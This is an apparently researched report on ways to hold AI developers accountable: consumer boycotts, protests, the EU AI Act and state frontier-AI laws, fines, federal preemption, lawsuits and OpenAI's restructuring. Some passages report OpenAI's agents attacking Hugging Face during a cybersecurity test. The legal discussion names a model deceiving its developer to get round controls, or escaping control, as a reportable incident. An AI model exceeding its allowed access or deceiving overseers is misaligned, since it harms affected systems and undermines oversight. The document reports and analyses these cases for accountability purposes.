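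Local opposition to data centres does not give residents a say over AI models. A zoning board can limit noise, but it has no authority over what a company trains inside the building. A serious shortage of computing power could slow training, but the company would still choose whether to cut research, safety testing or service to customers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to halt new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. This would turn local anger over electricity and water into leverage for national safety rules, although many opponents of a data centre might accept one that came with cheaper power and quieter fans.

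### QuitGPT

Consumers can act without waiting for a permit hearing. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, urging people to cancel ChatGPT because Greg Brockman had made a large donation to a pro-Trump super PAC and US immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology. It grew quickly after OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement at the end of February. Within days its organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but that count included people who had only signed up on the website or shared the campaign's messages.

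The best independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, which found that American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Downloads of Claude rose that day by about half, and the app reached the top of Apple's US chart. So the anger did change behaviour, at least briefly. But deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and some of Claude's new users may have just heard about it in the news. OpenAI had recently reported about 50 million paying subscribers, so even if all 1.5 million people had been subscribers and had cancelled, it would have lost about 3 per cent of its paying subscribers.

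Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. Employees, journalists and legal experts were criticising the agreement at the same time, so the new wording cannot be attributed to the boycott alone.

OpenAI is a better target for a boycott than Anthropic because it has a consumer brand, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Office workers cannot cancel a model their employer has bought, and people who use ChatGPT for free have no payment to withhold. Governments are even harder to influence because they may be buying the service the boycott opposes.

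Users also see little of what they might object to. They heard about the Pentagon deal because OpenAI announced it, but they cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether its maker skipped a safety test. They cannot easily check whether a company has kept a promise that ended a boycott. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help either. Anyone who left ChatGPT for Gemini in March over military work saw Google sign its own classified agreement in April.

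### Protests outside the laboratories

Street protests against AI companies have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse Google of breaking its safety commitments. That September an activist, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI, but it did not. A few hundred people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, and about 200 marched in San Francisco in March to ask the companies to commit to a pause if their competitors did the same.

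Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed pacing AI development six months later, but by then the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation had put far more visible pressure on them than the marches had. The marches also drew far fewer people than the fight over data centres. TechSpot reports that a petition against one proposed site in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in one quarter.

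## What can legislators and regulators compel?

Unlike a petition, a law can force an AI company to open its records. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Companies must publish safety plans, describe new models and report serious accidents, and in Illinois they will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The American laws give officials no clear power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, and their fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

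### Six laws

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

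The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose duties began in January 2026, according to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of this almost word for word.

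Two more California laws, passed in September 2026, regulate auditors. *SB 813* will have the state designate expert auditors (GovBuddy, 2026), and *AB 1405* will require auditors to register (CalMatters, 2026).

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; for the largest models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
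| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, model reports, internal-risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Show expertise and independence, report yearly | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
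| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Register and avoid conflicts of interest | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure of major owners | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
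| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As the RAISE Act, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

These laws do little for the Google staff who object to the Pentagon's use of Gemini. All three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

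### What developers can still keep from the public

The state laws make a safety promise more binding than Google's old weapons pledge, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the developer can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer also runs less risk of breaking its promises if they are vague.

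SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
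- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does less damage than the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe could probably count only as the last kind. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied.

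If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may pass a report to the legislature or the governor, and from January 2027 they must also send both of them a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The public therefore depends on officials to recognise a problem and act on it.

Illinois requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins point out that neither California nor New York does. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking.

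The developer must publish the summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act also lets the developer redact the copy that the attorney general can request, for instance to protect trade secrets. Another clause mentions unredacted audit reports in officials' possession, so they may sometimes get the full text, but the Act does not plainly entitle them to it. An attorney general who cannot read the important passages may struggle to prove a violation.

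California will regulate auditors but will not require frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, no developer has to use a designated auditor, and the California State Senate press release calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or help defend itself in court. The auditor register under AB 1405 need not open until 2029, a year after Illinois' audits begin.

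### How much would a fine hurt?

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so its attorney general would need to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum, ignoring the exchange rate. New York or Illinois would need to prove 201, because each violation after the first can cost the developer up to $3 million.

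OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. At that rate, it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The Business Times reported that the rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026, which cuts the time to 13 minutes. The state penalties are fixed sums, so they weaken as a company grows, while a percentage fine rises with its revenue.

The Commission must set a fine in proportion to the breach, so it may be less than the maximum. The Commission could collect a fine more easily than the European regulators who fined Clearview AI, because the large developers have customers and offices in the EU. A state penalty might harm a company by more than the amount it has to pay if it came with a public finding that the company had misled people about safety. But the money alone would not deter a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from releasing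 a model early.

### Could a regulator stop a model?

The European Commission has stronger powers than the power to fine. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. However, the Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the market, so it largely doesn't cover a model used only inside an American laboratory. The state laws cover internal use, but they only require developers to provide information about it.

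New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A company can meet this requirement without showing that the model is safe, by identifying itself, its offices and its major owners and paying its share of the costs.

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development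 until the country has a federal agency to protect the public from AI.

An emergency power would fill the largest gap in the American laws, but the official holding it would need to learn of the danger in time. A commerce secretary also answers to the president, who might not want to stop a company he considers vital to competing with China. The secretary could also misuse the power against a company the president disliked. Requiring published reasons and quick court review would reduce the risk of misuse without removing the power to act in an emergency.

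### What officials have done so far

Existing laws can have more immediate effects than new AI laws. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The regulator could impose a penalty that OpenAI wanted to avoid, it asked for changes that engineers could make quickly, and it did not have to judge whether the model itself was dangerous.

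The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships. A year later its staff published a report on the partnerships' terms, which included commitments by AI developers to spend money on their investors' cloud services. The inquiry made information from private contracts public but did not itself change the contracts.

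The agency has since begun a wider investigation of AI companies. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Little else has been disclosed, as is normal for an open investigation, so the public cannot yet judge whether the companies have told the agency anything important.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios. By then OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had already published reports on it, so the most detailed public account came from outside Congress. Hawley's party will be in the minority from January, which will make the inquiry harder to pursue.

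The European Commission has sent information requests, and an Australian parliamentary hearing has taken up the subject. The Commission can fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request under the AI Act, but the answers may stay confidential. A parliamentary committee usually holds its hearings in public but cannot fine a developer for how it trains a model.

More inquiries are likely in Washington. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group that plans to assess the causes of AI system failures. It will rely on contacts in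 industry and government, so companies could decline to help.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

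The accord's terms resemble those of Illinois' law, SB 315, and it has some advantages, since it applies nationwide and includes xAI, which had been absent from the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings would face no legal penalty under the accord. Under SB 315, failing to hire an auditor breaks the law, and a company cannot withdraw from that duty.

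A voluntary promise can have some legal effect. The FTC has long considered it deceptive for companies to break public privacy promises to consumers, and it might treat broken safety promises the same way. State law also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. If a company copied the accord's commitments into its framework, those commitments would become enforceable until it changed the framework again.

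### Who may regulate AI, the states or Congress?

Most of the binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws, which Congress could override with a single statute. California's SB 53 similarly overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot write stricter rules for OpenAI or Anthropic on that subject.

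In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

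Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and an agency can override one only with powers Congress has given it. But the administration can still make a law hard for a state to keep. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, which dealt mainly with AI used in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices. The state had already postponed the original once over doubts about it, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

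The FRONTIER Act could override state laws, which executive orders cannot do. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft in June that would displace state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all regulate in these areas, though the word "new" leaves room to argue over whether the bill would override laws already in force.

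On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She has not published the full text. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that she might proceed without Obernolte. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

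The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argues for one national rule. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

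Its president, Matt Schruers, made a more practical argument at a December debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that states may define an AI product differently or impose requirements that are hard to satisfy together, and that small companies can least afford the lawyers. This is a reasonable concern about AI rules in general, but it has less force against the frontier laws because California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A large developer can meet both deadlines for incident reports by following the shorter one.

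Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that the states had acted because Congress had not. States can try different rules and show Congress which ones work. He warned that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a temporary ban could prevent states from responding to an unforeseen danger. But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the frontier laws address. So he disagrees with Schruers more about child safety, deepfakes and fraud than about SB 53. Butler wants Congress to pass a national law that matches the strongest state protections.

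Trahan's approach would preserve stricter laws, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years and gave regulators the full report. Illinois requires an audit every year but lets the company redact the copy that officials see. Neither rule is clearly more protective, and companies would probably ask a court to choose.

### Did companies weaken the laws?

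New York's RAISE Act lost some of its strongest provisions after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million. The original also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required them to report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, if this showed a greater risk of such harm. That requirement might have covered the Hugging Face attack more clearly than the present wording does.

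Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could justify replacing a vague phrase such as "unreasonable risk", but it does not explain the smaller fines. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, which companies would welcome. They also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so not all the changes favoured industry. The text shows that the law became weaker overall, but it does not show who persuaded the governor.

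The evidence of influence is more direct in Europe. In 2023 TIME published a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials that argued GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system. The text the European Parliament adopted that June did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, although an earlier draft had leaned towards doing so. Other companies had lobbied for the same result, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) blames lobbying, resistance from member states and American trade pressure for diluting the EU AI Act, but it is an opinion article and does not trace any provision to a particular lobbyist.

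California legislators strengthened their auditor laws in one respect and weakened them in others. The first version of SB 813 would have protected developers from civil claims over models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law contains no such immunity, which is better for the public. But legislators also dropped a proposed state safety commission that the California State Assembly had described as setting standards for audits. In AB 1405, they removed a rule that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Auditors now only have to avoid seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

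Some companies have supported binding rules. Major companies opposed SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Lobbying against a bill can also fail. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

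A developer may give up little by supporting these laws. According to SB 53, the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes their competitors do the same. A developer may also back a mild state law in the hope that Congress will copy it instead of writing a harsher one. Support for SB 315 is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a yearly audit creates a new burden and gives outsiders access to documents the company would otherwise keep private.

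Companies also influence the rules because they have knowledge that officials need. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state must consult labour and consumer organisations "as appropriate" and may include them in the groups, but does not have to. Cohen and Suzor (2024) observe in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that civil society groups often lack the technical expertise and money to take part. They argue that the public needs independent sources of information to challenge companies' decisions.

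Excluding company engineers would be a mistake, since they know which tests are feasible and where models fail. The state also needs its own staff who can tell whether an engineer's objection is technical or commercial. New York can pay for them because the RAISE Act charges large developers for the cost of running its new office. Legislators could also guarantee unions and consumer groups seats on such working groups and give them money to hire their own experts.

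## What can courts and state attorneys general compel?

A lawsuit can make a company's internal messages public, whereas the evidence a regulator gathers may stay confidential. A judge can also make executives testify under oath, order the company to pay people it has harmed, and require or forbid particular conduct. But a court acts only when someone sues, and an ordinary claimant must usually show an injury of their own that the law recognises. The parents of a child who died after talking to a chatbot may be able to show one, but a citizen cannot sue just because they think OpenAI is developing AI too fast.

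The law lets state attorneys general sue on the public's behalf, so they do not have to show that they were personally harmed. Voters elect them in 43 states, including California and Delaware, the two that matter most to OpenAI.

| Case | Claim | Stage by December 2026 | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | No reported verdict | Introduced parental controls soon after the suit |
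| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | Settled on secret terms | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Anthropic copied pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement approved | Must destroy the pirated files |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI | OpenAI trained models on articles without permission | No reported ruling on fair use | No change to training traceable to the suit |
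| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose | Main claims rejected as too late; others continue | Nothing by court order |
| California v. OpenAI | OpenAI tested dangerous models unsafely and misled the public | Filed on 16 November | Too early to tell |

### When a chatbot user dies

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they say chat logs show ChatGPT validating Adam's "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the chatbot.

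The defence concerns causation, which is often the hardest thing for families to prove. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, with some exceptions. Even chat logs, which record exactly what a chatbot wrote, cannot show what the person would have done without it. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, try to address this problem in a suit filed in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he had no history of mental illness and that police identified long, personalised philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor.

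Causation may be easier to show in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI's public rules for its models do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. The family's lawyers say this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the stricter guardrail. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

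OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Wan had used, from its consumer app. No judge ordered either change, and journalists, legislators and regulators were pressing the company about the same harms, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason. The Habibs want a court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe.

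A settlement can deprive the public of a verdict and of evidence, as the Character.AI cases show. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. That October, Character.AI said it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. The families were entitled to settle, but the agreement meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot was defective, and that evidence about what Google knew might never come out.

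Some disputes never reach a public courtroom because the user has accepted an arbitration clause. OpenAI's terms send most claims by American users to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out in time. One mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms when he was 15. The clauses are less useful to companies against people who never used the product, such as the family of a woman in Greenwich, Connecticut, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. The clauses also do not stop the government from suing. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a public agency may sue an employer even if the worker has agreed to arbitrate. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI,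 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### $1.5 billion for pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he found that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a permanent library, so the company still faced a trial over damages.

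Anthropic settled because the possible award was so large. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, so the maximum for the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and owners had claimed 91 per cent of the books by the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026)). The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* adds that the judge rejected complaints that the sum was too small and cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to just over $101 million.

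The settlement left out most of the seven million files. Many were duplicates, and the class included only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies but may keep its models. It had started buying and scanning printed books before the lawsuit, so the case did not cause its largest change of practice.

At the end of 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion, and the settlement equalled 17 per cent of that. Reuters reported that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which made the same settlement equal to about 2 per cent. Anthropic was paying in instalments over two years, so much of the money fell due after its revenue had grown sevenfold.

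Like the fixed fines in state AI laws, a court award deters a company less as the company grows, and slow litigation gives it time to grow before it pays. If a company expects its revenue to grow sevenfold before it has to pay, a $1.5 billion liability will take about the same share of its revenue as a $210 million one would today. If breaking the law also helps the company grow faster, by getting a better model to market first, it may gain more than it pays. A large award may still be harder to pay than its share of revenue suggests, because a company that spends heavily on computing power may have little profit.

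Deterrence also depends on what the company gained by breaking the law. If a printed book costs $25, Anthropic's settlement paid 120 times the price of each book. Alsup had allowed Anthropic to buy books and train on them, so piracy saved it little by comparison. Another developer would be foolish to do the same. A fixed award deters much less when obeying the law would mean delaying a model worth billions.

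### What the newspapers found

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought their own claims. By November 2026 publishers were claiming rights in 10.8 million works and still waiting for Judge Sidney Stein to rule on requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

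The suit has already forced the companies to reveal internal statements and data that bear on fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports on statements that became public in September. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, and Greg Brockman had replied "ah nice" when told that employees had found a way round the newspaper's paywall. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Microsoft's data showed that readers using its Copilot chatbot were 83 to 93 per cent less likely to click through to two newspapers' sites than readers using its ordinary search engine.

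Some lawyers told Digiday that Turley's words probably destroyed the defence, while others thought the documents damaging but not decisive. The Justice Department, whose view doesn't bind the judge, sided with OpenAI and argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

Court-ordered disclosure can also affect people outside the case. In the publishers' copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million user conversations, with identifying details removed, so they could test how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. The publishers get evidence only about their own claims, so a copyright case is unlikely to reveal how OpenAI tests a model for dangerous abilities.

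The Times has asked the court to order the destruction of models that contain its work. Such an order would worry OpenAI far more than a fixed payment, because the more valuable the models are, the more the company would lose. But a judge might find the order disproportionate and award damages instead.

### Musk loses on time

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the value of the suit at $150 billion.

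On 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an account in Chinese, explains that the verdict form told jurors to stop if they found that the time limit had passed. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's competition law claims continue alongside mediation, though the judge has expressed doubt about them because AI companies compete so fiercely.

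Musk was a poor representative of the public because he owns xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join the suit, doubting that it served the public interest. But Musk's lawyers obtained information that others could use. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, cites court documents showing that Sam Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

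OpenAI used the same legal powers against its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed several nonprofits, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. One was Encode, which had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring and had campaigned for California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for private messages about that bill. A small group may need to hire a lawyer to answer a subpoena that costs a large company little to send.

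### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. If the directors gave those assets away, the general public would lose out but would ordinarily have no standing to sue. The law therefore makes the state attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's assets. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had this power because OpenAI was incorporated there. Bonta, California's attorney general, had it because the charity operated and held assets in his state.

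By 2024 the nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of the company that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit was also entitled to the company's profits above a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to give the nonprofit shares in place of control. Either attorney general could have asked a court to block this as a misuse of charitable property. SoftBank, a major investor, could cut its funding if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, so even the threat of a long case gave Bonta and Jennings something close to a veto in practice.

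In April 2025, a coalition called Not For Private Gain tried to persuade the attorneys general to use their power by publishing an open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors, AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, and others. The signers asked them to stop the restructuring, demand answers about how it served the mission, and ensure that the nonprofit stayed in control under an independent board. The signers could not vote the directors out, and most of them probably had no right to sue, but their letter gave evidence and legal arguments to two officials who had power over the company.

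On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI kept the other main part of the plan, which removed the cap on investors' returns. The coalition objected that formal control might mean little if the directors answered to investors in practice.

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the revised plan on 28 October 2025. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety and charitable assets. The main conditions were these:

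- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must put the mission first and may not weigh investors' financial interests against it.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
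- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. It also promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. This was much more than the coalition would have won by petitioning only OpenAI. The terms are also harder to abandon than Google's weapons pledge, because an attorney general can go to court over a breach. But the coalition lost on the profit cap, so if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, most of the gains that the old structure reserved for the charity will go to investors.

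### From conditions to a lawsuit

OpenAI met the deadline for appointing a second Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the company's board when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. It adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks from its models, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The conditions also require the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and money. Not For Private Gain had already questioned in November 2025 whether a few part-time directors could do the committee's work. It opposes the restructuring, but its concern points to a real difficulty for the attorneys general. They can easily count independent directors, but they need access to internal records to prove that a committee lacks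 staff or that a director put profit first.

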